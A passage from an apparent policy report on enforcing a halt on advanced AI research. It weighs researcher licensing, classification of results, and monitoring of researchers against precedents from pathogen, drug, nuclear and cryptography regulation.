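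Penalties are mild. The unit confirmed 146 breaches in 2024 and issued 177 remedies: 139 pieces of advice from an inspector, 36 letters of reprimand and two formal notices to put something right. Nobody lost a personal licence as a penalty. The unit reserves that penalty for the most serious cases, such as a scientist who disregards the law and causes avoidable suffering. Animal Aid, which campaigns against animal experiments, complains that nobody has ever been prosecuted for harming a laboratory animal.

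The unit learned of nearly all these breaches from the people it regulates. Establishments reported 101 of the 146 themselves, and project licence holders disclosed another 36 in the reports they must file when an experiment exceeds its limits. Audits found four. People probably report their mistakes because they expect advice rather than severe punishment. A regulator that depends on such reports will learn about honest errors, but it will rarely catch someone who is hiding an experiment, and enforcing a halt depends most on catching such people.

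### Security checks for dangerous pathogens

In the United States, anyone who wants access to a select agent, one of the listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, must first pass a security risk assessment. The FBI searches electronic records for facts that disqualify the person by statute, and an approval lasts three years. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024.

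The program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and turned down 18 people, or about one in 235 decisions. The rate per person may differ slightly, because one scientist can need approval at several laboratories. Of the 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of a serious crime, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one had a "mental defect," the statute's term. Four people appealed, and none succeeded. In the previous nine years, the program issued between 10 and 30 refusals a year.

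People who know they would fail the checks seldom apply, so a low refusal rate does not show that the checks are useless. The fixed list also leaves officials little room to punish someone they dislike. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded after an inspection that the checks provide a clear standard for access.

Records only show what a person has already done and been caught doing. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had posted the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins had kept working there for years after Congress introduced the checks. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents must now also assess whether their staff are suitable, both before and after hiring them. This might catch more, but managers have to judge a colleague's character and state of mind, which is far more intrusive than searching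 court records.

### Registration to study Schedule I drugs

American law puts drugs such as heroin and LSD in Schedule I, the category for substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Researchers need a separate registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to study them. Health officials review the scientist's qualifications and the research plan, and the DEA checks how the laboratory will store the drug. The registration therefore covers the scientist, the project and the laboratory, and a problem with any of them delays the work.

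Licensing for research on controlled drugs has often been slow. In 2020 the director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. In Britain, which has a similar rule, the pharmacologist David Nutt estimated in 2013 that a licence took about a year to get and cost about £5,000. Only four British hospitals held one.

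It is harder to measure how much research these rules prevented. Before the United States banned LSD, doctors had published more than a thousand papers on its use in patients. Clinical work then nearly stopped for decades, and licensing was one of several causes. The manufacturer had withdrawn the drug in 1965, five years before Schedule I existed, regulators had begun to demand better trials of every medicine, and the drug's reputation discouraged funders. Counts of refused licenses also leave out scientists who chose another subject because of the paperwork.

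Congress evidently thought the process was too slow. The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025 lets scientists already registered for Schedule I or II drugs begin certain federally supported or approved studies 30 days after giving notice. When other researchers apply to do such studies, officials have 45 days to register them or begin proceedings to refuse.

### A plan to license pathogen researchers

The most developed proposal for licensing scientists because their discoveries might be catastrophic is *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2007), by John Steinbruner and colleagues at the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies. It called for a treaty requiring every scientist, student and technician doing covered research to hold a licence, whether they worked in a university, a company or a government laboratory.

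An applicant would have to be technically qualified, by degree or experience, and complete training in how others might misuse the work. Officials could refuse someone whose background made them unsuitable for the work, such as a person who had broken safety rules. Secretaries, janitors and other students in a licensed laboratory would go through a simpler check. The plan warns against rejecting people for political reasons, but relies on the oversight bodies' rules and limited powers to prevent it.

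As well as licensing researchers, the system would require independent reviewers to approve each project before it began. Local committees would review the least dangerous projects, national bodies the moderately dangerous ones, and an international authority any that could endanger a large part of humanity. Each level would keep its own records, and higher levels would need permission from the level below to open them. This rule would help prevent a central file on every scientist, and an AI scheme could copy it.

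CISSM expected the system to guard mainly against honest misjudgement. The argument was that scientists might accept review as a professional standard because most trust their own intentions but are less sure of their colleagues. But Brickley reported in *Science police needed?* that Steinbruner was used to a strong negative reaction from scientists when he presented an earlier version of the idea. No government adopted the plan.

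The main condition in CISSM's plan is that a legal duty must be precisely defined and limited to research that carries the danger. This would be difficult to meet in AI. The plan could start from named organisms and measurable properties, such as how easily a disease spreads. The draft treaty's phrase "materially advance toward ASI" gives no comparable starting point, so a researcher could not be certain whether a project needed a licence.

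### Vetting by nationality

Governments also vet researchers by nationality. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An employer may therefore need a "deemed export" licence before a foreign engineer can join a project. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, and so is fundamental research, which is work that researchers intend to publish freely. Scher and colleagues list deemed exports among the existing rules that the United States might use to contain restricted AI research.

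The exemption for fundamental research keeps most universities outside the system. A halt would have to narrow that exemption, because it protects open research such as a paper on cheaper training. Researchers whose work falls outside the exemption can face prison. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with data from an Air Force project on drones. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the similar rules for military technology, and he was sentenced to four years in prison.

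Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme vets people before they arrive. Since 2007 many foreign postgraduate students have needed a certificate to study subjects with military uses, and since 2021 foreign researchers have needed one too. The subjects include computer science and AI. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt. According to figures the Guardian obtained, the Foreign Office turned down 1,104 Chinese scientists and students in 2022, up from 13 in 2016. Part of the rise must come from adding researchers to the scheme.

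In April 2025 the Dutch government published a draft law for consultation that would have the state screen researchers and master's students who want access to the most sensitive knowledge. Universities already do this screening themselves, but without the information that security services hold.

The American pathogen checks turned down 18 people in a year, on factual grounds that applicants could look up beforehand, while the British scheme turned down more than a thousand people from one country based on an official's estimate of what their knowledge might be used for. Some of the British refusals may have been justified, but an outsider cannot tell which.

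Screening by nationality would also be a poor way to enforce a halt. Export rules are meant to keep one country ahead of its rivals, whereas a halt is meant to stop everyone. A model trained by an American citizen would be as dangerous as one trained by a foreign visitor. China, which would be one of the coalition's two leaders, is also unlikely to accept rules that treat its citizens as suspects. CISSM proposed basing access to sensitive findings on professional qualifications and documented responsibility rather than nationality.

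### Who would need an AI licence

An AI licensing scheme could cover anything from the staff of a few companies to everyone who writes software. The table applies two ratios from the systems above: one regulator for every 394 licence holders in British animal research, and one refusal in every 235 decisions in American pathogen research.

| Who needs a licence | People worldwide | Regulators | Refusals in the first round |
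|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | 13 | 21 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 178 | 298 |
| All professional programmers | 47 million | 119,000 | 200,000 |

These figures are only a guide to scale, because the British regulators do other work besides licensing people, and the pathogen applicants are an unusual group whose employers have already chosen them. Still, a government could run either of the smaller schemes with a modest office. The largest would need a very large staff, and would bar 200,000 people from their profession even if officials refused applicants as rarely as they do for work with pathogens.

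Programmers have also shown little interest in licences. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it when the boards decided to drop it, since hardly any software job required a licence.

The most practical rule would start with computing hardware, since the draft treaty already puts large clusters and mid-sized training runs under inspection. A government could require a licence to direct such a run or to do what the treaty calls controlled research. Nobody could hold a licence for prohibited research. The licensing requirement would cover most technical staff at the large companies and some academics, perhaps slightly more people than in the first row of the table.

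### Grounds for refusal

The American list of grounds for barring people from work with dangerous pathogens is a good model in form because it is short and fixed, but the grounds themselves would not suit AI research well. A drug conviction has little bearing on whether somebody will secretly train an AI model. Better grounds would be a proven breach of the halt, a false statement to inspectors, or failure to complete training in the rules.

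Officials would also be tempted to refuse licences to researchers who publicly call the halt a mistake, since they may look like the people most likely to break it. Refusing on that ground would make licensing a test of political opinion, and American judges would almost certainly strike down the refusal if the reason became known. A vague ground such as "unreliability" would let an official act on the same suspicion without stating it.

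Procedure matters as much as the list. Applicants should receive a decision with written reasons within a fixed time, and should be able to appeal to somebody outside the agency. The deadline also has to cover simple questions, such as whether a project needs a license at all. Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues wrote in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (2023) that federal reviews of the riskiest pathogen research had reportedly been quite slow, as had replies to scientists who only asked whether their work needed review and learned that it didn't.

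American law gives more protection to people who already have a licence than to those applying for one. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state could not suspend a driver's licence without a suitable hearing, because the driver may depend on it for a living. Mark and Scher advise regulators of AI companies to define what a laboratory is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Their advice also applies to licences for individual researchers. Somebody with ten years' experience in machine learning would start with no licence and little protection, unless the law automatically licensed everyone already in the field.

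The licence should also cover only running experiments. If researchers needed one to publish or discuss their ideas, the courts would apply the safeguards that *Freedman* requires of censors. Calling research a licensed profession would not avoid this, because in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

### Students and amateurs

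In Britain, even beginners in animal research need a personal licence before their first procedure, and they then work under supervision. In American pathogen laboratories, people whose duties never give them access to a select agent need no security risk assessment, but should have an escort who has passed one, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. In AI, a doctoral student could work on a monitored cluster while a licensed supervisor took responsibility for the experiments. Ordinary courses would need no licence because they include nothing restricted.

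Even so, supervisors would have a reason to avoid students who looked risky, such as those from countries the government distrusts. The state could claim that it had refused nobody. Giving students their own inexpensive provisional licences would reduce that problem.

Amateurs would be harder to license. Someone who experiments at home on a gaming computer works without an employer, a supervisor or a monitored facility. Requiring a licence for such experiments would in effect require one for owning a computer, while exempting amateurs would leave out some of the people whose work could undermine a halt. Exemption is still the better choice, because officials could not enforce a licence requirement without looking inside private homes. The general ban on prohibited research would still apply to amateurs.

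An amateur might also accidentally discover something restricted. The draft treaty calls for each country to set up a secure way to report such discoveries. This would work best if people who reported promptly were protected from punishment, as British laboratories have come to expect for honest mistakes. Otherwise, the safest course for the discoverer would be to say nothing or post the idea anonymously.

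### Why AI offers weaker control points

Licences in the older fields work because somebody other than the police checks them, so a scientist without permission has trouble even starting. A chemical supplier will not ship LSD to an unregistered laboratory. A scientist cannot lawfully obtain anthrax without dealing with a registered institution, and the select agent program had to approve all 231 transfers that scientists wanted to make in 2024. In Britain, the breeders who supply laboratory animals also need licences.

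An AI researcher can run a first experiment with only a computer, free online data and knowledge of the field, without needing a supplier's approval. About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible on a cluster small enough to stay unregistered.

Employers, data centres and cloud computing companies could still check a licence before giving someone a job or an account on a large cluster. These checks would stop an unlicensed person from scaling up an idea, which has some value because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones. They would not prevent that person from coming up with the idea, or a government from licensing its own secret programme.

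AI systems weaken the control further. One licensed person may soon direct as much research as a whole department does now, without colleagues to notice a violation. The licence holder would have to be responsible for what the systems do, much as a British project licence holder is responsible for a team, but this would not cover an unlicensed person using a copied model.

### A known population, and careers that end without a trial

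The main benefit of licensing is that the authorities would know who works in the field, and each of those people would have a license to lose. Prison is a remote threat to someone who does not expect to be caught or convicted. Losing a well-paid career is easier to imagine, and a regulator can revoke a license on less evidence than a criminal court requires. Renewal every few years would also give officials a regular occasion to explain rule changes.

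Much of this benefit already exists for employees of the leading AI companies, the group that is easiest to license. These companies publish the names of thousands of contributors to their models, and inspectors could ask for the rest. Employees who break the law already risk their jobs, so a licence would mainly add a penalty that follows them from one employer to the next. Licensing would reveal more about people outside the companies, but only about those who chose to apply.

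The main drawback comes from the same power. Prosecutors had to prove Roth's guilt to a jury beyond reasonable doubt to imprison him, but an agency might need only to decide that a breach was more likely than not, or to leave a renewal application unanswered, to end an AI researcher's career. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 without being charged with any crime. Even if officials never abused the power, a researcher whose renewal was due might hesitate to criticise them or to report that a favoured company was cheating.

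Losing a license would be harder on a researcher during a halt, which would already have closed much of the field. Someone who had spent fifteen years on training methods would have few other places to use that skill unless a government paid for the move.

Several limits would reduce the danger. Officials could respond to most errors with advice or retraining, as they do in Britain. They could suspend a licence at once in an emergency, but only for a few weeks. To revoke it permanently, the agency would have to prove its case to an independent tribunal. These limits would slow the regulator down even when it was right. But a few weeks' delay for a hearing seems acceptable once the person's access to the machines has been suspended, since a secret training run might last for months.

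A narrower measure would keep most of the benefit. Governments could register large computing clusters, as they register facilities that handle dangerous pathogens, and check only the people who use them against a short, published list of disqualifying grounds. Someone who failed would lose access to those clusters but could still teach, publish, write software and experiment on small machines. That would be a serious loss for a specialist in large-scale training, but much less serious than exclusion from the profession. The measure would do nothing about a small team with eight H100s, but full licensing would hardly do better, because such a team has no reason to apply.

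## What would classifying AI results involve?

A licence controls who may do an experiment. Classification restricts who may share the finding, and someone who passes on a classified training method can go to prison. American law offers three ways to make information secret, which differ mainly in how far they reach beyond the government's own work. That reach matters for AI because private companies do most of the leading research.

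### Three kinds of official secret

Ordinary classification rests on an executive order that President Obama issued in 2009. Officials may classify information if they can expect its release to damage national security and if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A method that a company developed with its own money therefore falls outside the system. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. An earlier order, from 1978, stated the limit on private research more bluntly. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), officials could not classify private research that drew on no classified information until the government had acquired a property interest in it.

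Under NSDD-189, a 1985 Reagan administration directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it rather than impose a lesser restriction. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* reports that the Defense Department reaffirmed this rule in 2008, after complaints about new limits on unclassified work.

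No President appears to have revoked the directive since, though any of them could. Congress has meanwhile attached conditions to research money. The Association of American Universities notes that the defence act for 2025 denies Pentagon funding to universities that do fundamental research with certain listed institutions, and that the 2026 act extends the ban. A White House strategy of August 2026 would cut off high-risk entities from fundamental research funding, according to ExecutiveGov. These measures restrict who may take part in research but not what may be published, so the central rule of 1985 survives. Officials enforcing a halt who wanted to hold back one paragraph of a grant-funded AI paper would therefore have to classify it or change the directive.

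The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, covers much more, and AI has no equivalent law. The act applies to all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to generate energy. This data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret without anyone having to classify it, and it stays secret until officials release it. Even a physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home has created a state secret. In 1979, the physicist could have gotten ten years in prison for disclosing it with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help another country.

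The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also reaches private work, but only when the inventor applies for a patent. Patent Office staff pass sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head thinks publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) explains. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who deliberately breaks it risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*.

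The figures below for years through 2024 are from the Patent Office, as reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures for private inventors come from the video *Your patent sucks*. The other 2025 figures come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an essay dated 2024 but evidently updated since.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Of these, on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
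|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

The office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so the 2025 orders applied to about one in 5,900. Most of these orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. The system is cheap to run, since only a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 employees work on it.

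Patent secrecy orders would do little to enforce a halt on AI research. AI researchers usually post a paper online before anyone considers a patent, and an order cannot recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that wants to avoid an order can keep its method a trade secret and never apply for a patent.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government went to court to enforce the born-secret rule against a magazine and, six months later, against a student newspaper. Only the magazine's case produced a reasoned opinion. That February, Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, without access to classified documents. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy about the bomb protected nobody and kept the public out of a debate about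 nuclear weapons.

The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of it were secret under the Atomic Energy Act, and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 9 March the government obtained a temporary order against publication.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) replaced the temporary order on 26 March with an injunction that would last until a full trial. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country work faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, and Warren thought even a delay could be worth having.

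Warren also reasoned that wrongly banning publication would seriously damage press freedom but a later court could correct the mistake, while wrongly refusing a ban might contribute to a nuclear war. He therefore found that the government had met the Pentagon Papers standard of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Unlike Nixon's lawyers, the government also had a statute to rely on.

The ban did not stop others from publishing similar information. A reporter at another Wisconsin newspaper spent a week in public libraries and published an article on hydrogen bombs. In a talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (1979), the editor of *The Progressive* said the court order barred him from even saying whether that article was accurate. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified their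 letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

In August a California programmer, Charles Hansen, sent much the same information in a letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The government won a court order against a student paper in Berkeley on 15 September. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not known to have received the letter, published it. The government dropped both cases on 17 September, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. The Justice Department considered prosecutions but brought none.

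The injunction therefore delayed publication by about six months, but in seeking it the government confirmed the secret. The government normally did not comment on the accuracy of articles on weapon design. To win in court, it needed the Secretary of Defense to swear that Morland had described the basic principles correctly.

An appeals court heard arguments but never ruled, so nobody knows whether the Constitution allows Congress to make a private citizen's ideas secret as soon as they exist. Warren did not discuss this concept directly. No higher court decided whether a writer can create a secret by putting public facts together, or whether helping another country to move faster counts as immediate harm. Warren's answer to the last question would help a government enforce a halt, because most papers on training methods help readers move faster by sparing them some approaches that don't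 work. But as Mark and Scher point out, the government in 1979 could prove how destructive the weapon was, and it has no comparable demonstration for superintelligence.

Officials seem to have valued the law mostly as a threat. At hearings of the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980, a congressman suggested to a Department of Energy lawyer that the threat of using the Act was more effective than the Act itself. The lawyer answered that this "may very well be true".

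### A proposal for classified AI research

Mark and Scher examine how Congress could extend this approach to AI, although they do not specifically endorse prioritizing it. One or more agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research, including work done without public money at universities and companies. Publishing classified AI research would carry the same penalties as publishing other classified information. Officials could release a result once they judged it safe, as the Atomic Energy Act has allowed since 1954 for nuclear data that poses no undue risk.

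The agency would need to act quickly, because a new training method would spread in far less time than it takes to issue a major federal rule. Such a rule normally goes through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with a month or two of public comment in between. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive these steps. They also advise against blanket research bans, which courts would probably strike down.

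They argue for the scheme on the grounds that controlling AI models is not enough if anyone can learn how to build one. In their analogy, chips are like uranium and better algorithms are like nuclear physics, so a government that controlled only chips would leave half of what is needed to build a model unprotected. They cautiously credit nuclear secrecy with helping to limit the use and spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, only nine states have them, and no terrorist group is known to have acquired one.

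The proposal doesn't specify whether AI results would be born secret, meaning classified from the moment they exist, or would become secret only when an official said so. A born-secret rule would bind researchers before anyone had seen their work, and many of them would hold state secrets without knowing it. Requiring an official decision would be fairer, but officials would have to see each result before its author posted it. They would therefore need prepublication review, inspectors inside laboratories, or some other way of discovering what people have found.

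### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Secrecy helped in at least one nuclear case. In 1940, before any law required it, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The Germans might have failed anyway, but publication would have corrected their mistake.

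That secret was a single number, and the physicists who held it knew what it was for. Congress could later define the subject of nuclear law fairly well, because a weapon design has few other uses. Research on training methods can't be separated by use in this way. If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act and wrote "all data concerning the design of general-purpose AI", it would classify most of the field, including textbooks. A narrower definition would need a measure such as how much computation a method saves, and the researcher often wouldn't know that until somebody had tested the method at scale.

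Physical bottlenecks probably did more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 aims to control nuclear materials but does not restrict information, which the House Committee on Government Operations read as an admission that the knowledge was effectively public already. Someone who learned a bomb design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone who learned a more efficient way to train AI might need only 16 unregistered H100s. Mark and Scher concede that the barriers are lower in AI and take this as a reason for a stricter secrecy regime. It is also a reason to doubt it would work, since each leak would do more harm.

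When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb worked for the government or its contractors and had already accepted secrecy. AI companies, by contrast, own their methods and might demand compensation if the state took control of those methods. Many of their researchers are foreign citizens, who cannot normally hold an American clearance, so classifying a company's main training method could bar part of the team that invented it from working on it.

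On the other hand, these companies already keep secrets, and their staff are used to it. The most useful thing classification could add is a criminal penalty, which might stop people from taking a method to their next employer when contracts apparently do not.

Inspectors enforcing a halt led by the United States and China could not recognise a forbidden method unless somebody told them what it was. Governments never had to solve this problem to keep nuclear secrets. The 1954 Act prohibited most exchanges of secret nuclear data with other nations until effective international safeguards existed. Under a joint halt, each side would have to show the other its most valuable findings, or accept that the other was classifying results in order to use them.

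### How long secrets have lasted

In the 1960s the laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how much protection secrecy gave. In the Nth Country Experiment, it asked a few physicists to design a bomb from published sources. They had recent doctorates, no experience with weapons and no access to classified designs. When they wanted to test a component, they described the test in detail and experienced staff told them what the result would have been.

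Two of them, David Dobson and Robert Selden, completed the work. They chose the harder kind of bomb, which uses explosives to crush a ball of plutonium, over the simpler kind, which fires one piece of uranium at another. By 1967, after about three person-years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Two decades of keeping such ideas classified had therefore gained the United States very little time against a competent beginner. The experiment did not test whether the pair could have obtained plutonium or built the device, and the simulated tests spared them work that a real team would have had to do.

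Cryptography is a better comparison with AI, because a reader needs no special materials to use a published result. British intelligence found the main method of public-key cryptography in 1973 and had it to itself for about four years. Differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing what it does to pairs of similar messages, stayed secret for much longer. Researchers at IBM knew of it by 1974 and designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard to resist it. The NSA, which already knew the technique, asked them to keep it secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990, and IBM confirmed its earlier discovery in 1994.

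That secret lasted at least 16 years. Few people outside government were looking for it at first, and they had little reason to look because the cipher was built to withstand the attack. Neither condition holds for AI research, and AI systems that do research can repeat the search that led to a classified result without seeing the result itself.

### What secrecy costs

Economists have studied patent secrecy because it lets them compare inventions that were kept secret with similar ones that were not. Daniel Gross examined the American programme of the Second World War, which put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders and released nearly all of them in 1945. Gross compared firms and technologies heavily affected by the orders with others less affected. Affected firms moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also held back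 commercial use of the hidden inventions and later inventions that would have built on them, but it did seem to keep the technology out of public view during the war.

Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri studied secrecy orders under the 1951 Act. They matched inventions that had been kept secret with similar ones that had not, and counted the later patents that cited or resembled each. The secret inventions had far fewer of these later patents, and the gap persisted after the orders ended. Both studies measure invention by patents, so they miss work that nobody patents. Officials also do not choose which inventions to keep secret at random, so matching may leave some differences between the secret inventions and the others.

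These findings are partly encouraging for a halt. The economists count lost follow-on research as a harm, but preventing that research would be the purpose of classifying dangerous training methods. The loss is harmful when the classified idea also has safe uses. A more efficient training method, for example, might improve a medical model as well as a general one, and classifying it would keep it from researchers working on either.

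Secrecy also tends to last longer than the reason for it. The House Committee on Government Operations describes radar-absorbing tiles used on a 1960s bomber. The tiles were classified, and by 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of scrap that it could not throw away. Melting the scrap would have made the furnace classified as well. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until 1975.

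Inventors can claim compensation, though few do. The Defense Department received 29 claims between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand secrecy orders it had requested. A claimant has to prove a loss, which is hard for someone who is barred from showing the invention to customers or investors. An AI researcher who wanted a career more than royalties would have even less evidence of a loss.

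### Claims that outsiders cannot check

People can dispute the outcome of a paper's review or the refusal of a licence, but classification also hides the evidence they would need. The Data Encryption Standard shows how this damages trust even when officials are telling the truth. Critics suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in part of the design. That part had made the cipher stronger, but the designers could not explain their choices without revealing differential cryptanalysis, so outsiders could not tell which of the agency's changes had weakened the cipher. The critics' suspicion of the agency was partly justified, because it had also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher weaker.

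Under a halt, a government would often need the public to believe that a method was dangerous or that a permitted model was safe. If the supporting experiments were secret, independent researchers could not confirm the claim or find any mistakes in it. *The Progressive* printed sworn statements from its case with the secret passages removed. In *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert says that every textbook on thermodynamics discusses a certain subject, but the name of the subject is deleted, so readers cannot judge whether the claim is true.

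Researchers may also be unable to find out what is forbidden. The criteria for secrecy orders are unpublished (Federation of American Scientists, 2018), and in 1980 the list of fields that interested the defence agencies was classified. A government could publish a guide to restricted AI methods, but a guide precise enough to warn honest researchers would also show dishonest ones where to look. A vague guide would lead cautious researchers to avoid whole subjects.

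The other difficulty is that prosecutors may have to discuss a secret in court to convict someone of revealing it, and the trial can confirm or spread what the law was meant to protect. Mark and Scher explain that officials therefore deal with most leaks through dismissals and other internal penalties. Since 1980 judges have been able to approve unclassified summaries of secret evidence, which helps when the dispute is about who leaked a document. In an AI case the dispute would often be about whether the method was an advance, and a jury could hardly decide that from a summary. When the editors of *The Progressive* asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, even his reply was classified, and they were not allowed to read it.

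Internal penalties work only on people who have a clearance to lose. The government couldn't use them against outsiders, such as a graduate student who had found the method independently, so it would have to choose between a difficult trial and no action.

### How much delay a halt would need

Defenders of secrecy can fairly answer that it need not last forever to be useful, as Warren argued about the hydrogen bomb. If a result stays secret for four years, governments have that time to register smaller clusters or test a new safety technique.

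In a 30-year halt, a method discovered in the first year would have to stay secret for 29 years, and one discovered in the last year for only one. If discoveries came at a steady rate, the average secret would have to last 15 years. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret just long enough to meet that average. Public-key cryptography stayed secret for about a quarter of that time, and the hydrogen bomb article for about a thirtieth.

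Shorter delays only postpone the problem. In the earlier example, training efficiency triples each year, and a job that once took 16 H100s two years takes three days by the fifth year of a halt. If officials managed to hide every important advance for four years, the same point would arrive in the ninth year, with 21 years of the halt left. The real delay might be longer, because people can't build on advances they can't read about, but it would be shorter if even one important method leaked.

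Classification looks most useful for a large, sudden advance that a few people make inside a registered facility. Those people would be easy to identify and could agree, as a condition of using the machines, to government control of any restricted result. The government could then probably use ordinary classification, without a born-secret law for everyone else. The agreement would not bind a small team working elsewhere, which might reach the same result a few years later and publish it.

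## What would monitoring researchers' communications involve?

Reviewers, licensing boards and classification officers mostly deal with people who come to them. Officials would notice a small team that never submits a paper or applies for a licence only if somebody reported it or they were already watching. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find secret projects, and also lists several milder ways to observe researchers.

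### From job records to intercepted messages

The table lists the main proposals from least to most intrusive. They come from Scher's catalogue and Articles IX and X of the draft treaty. The proposals often don't specify what would lead an official to look at a particular person, so parts of the last column are inferences.

| Measure | Whose information | Who sees it | What leads a person to look |
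|---|---|---|---|
| Employment tracking | People who did restricted research or work close to it | Treaty officials | An unexplained change of job |
| Interviews | The same people, and relevant officials | American and Chinese interviewers | Nothing further; a person is present from the start |
| Software on work devices | High-risk researchers and staff of high-risk organisations | Software, then inspectors | An alert from the software |
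| Secured workplaces | The same people | Inspectors and security staff | Unusual network activity or door records |
| Polygraph tests | High-risk researchers, and officials likely to know of a secret project | An examiner | Nothing further |
| Search warrants | A suspect, and anyone in the suspect's files | Investigators | Evidence that satisfies a judge |
| Interception of known targets | High-risk people and everyone they write to | Intelligence analysts | An agency's choice of target |
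| Searching for unknown targets | Potentially anyone | Software, then analysts | A match with a suspicious pattern |

Employment tracking needs little more than a name, an employer and a job title, which many researchers already post online. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. AI researchers might accept a register more readily if it came with help finding a job.

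Interviewing 5,000 company researchers for two hours each per year would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time interviewers. Under the draft, a researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a scientist in California with parents in Shanghai might still fear Chinese interviewers even if they asked nothing improper.

Many companies already run software that logs activity on work computers and blocks leaks of confidential files. Having outside inspectors oversee it would be new. Scher suggests automated analysis to preserve privacy, but the software would still process whatever employees wrote on those machines, including complaints about a manager or messages to a union.

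Secured workplaces would resemble the phone-free rooms where officials read secret documents. They would end remote work for the people covered and cut them off from colleagues elsewhere for most of the day. Scher ranks these workplaces last of the 12 measures for declared organisations.

A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. The CIA and the NSA test all their staff, although scientists have not established that the test screens people reliably. Scher would use a poor result only as a reason to investigate further. The National Research Council illustrated the problem in 2003 with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people.

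A search warrant lets investigators go through a person's home, computers and files, which may be worse for that person than having some messages intercepted. It ranks below interception here because officials need evidence about a particular suspect, and the suspect normally finds out. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches. The draft treaty also allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country, if its Executive Council agrees unanimously. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar right, which no country has ever used.

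Intelligence agencies could intercept the messages of known specialists and search financial records for signs of chip rentals or hiring. The draft relies heavily on each member's own agencies, and forbids members to interfere with one another's monitoring or deliberately conceal things from it. Arms control treaties contain the same ban, but mostly to protect satellites and other sensors that observe weapons. In a treaty about research, the drafters would have to decide whether a government could still advise its scientists to encrypt their email.

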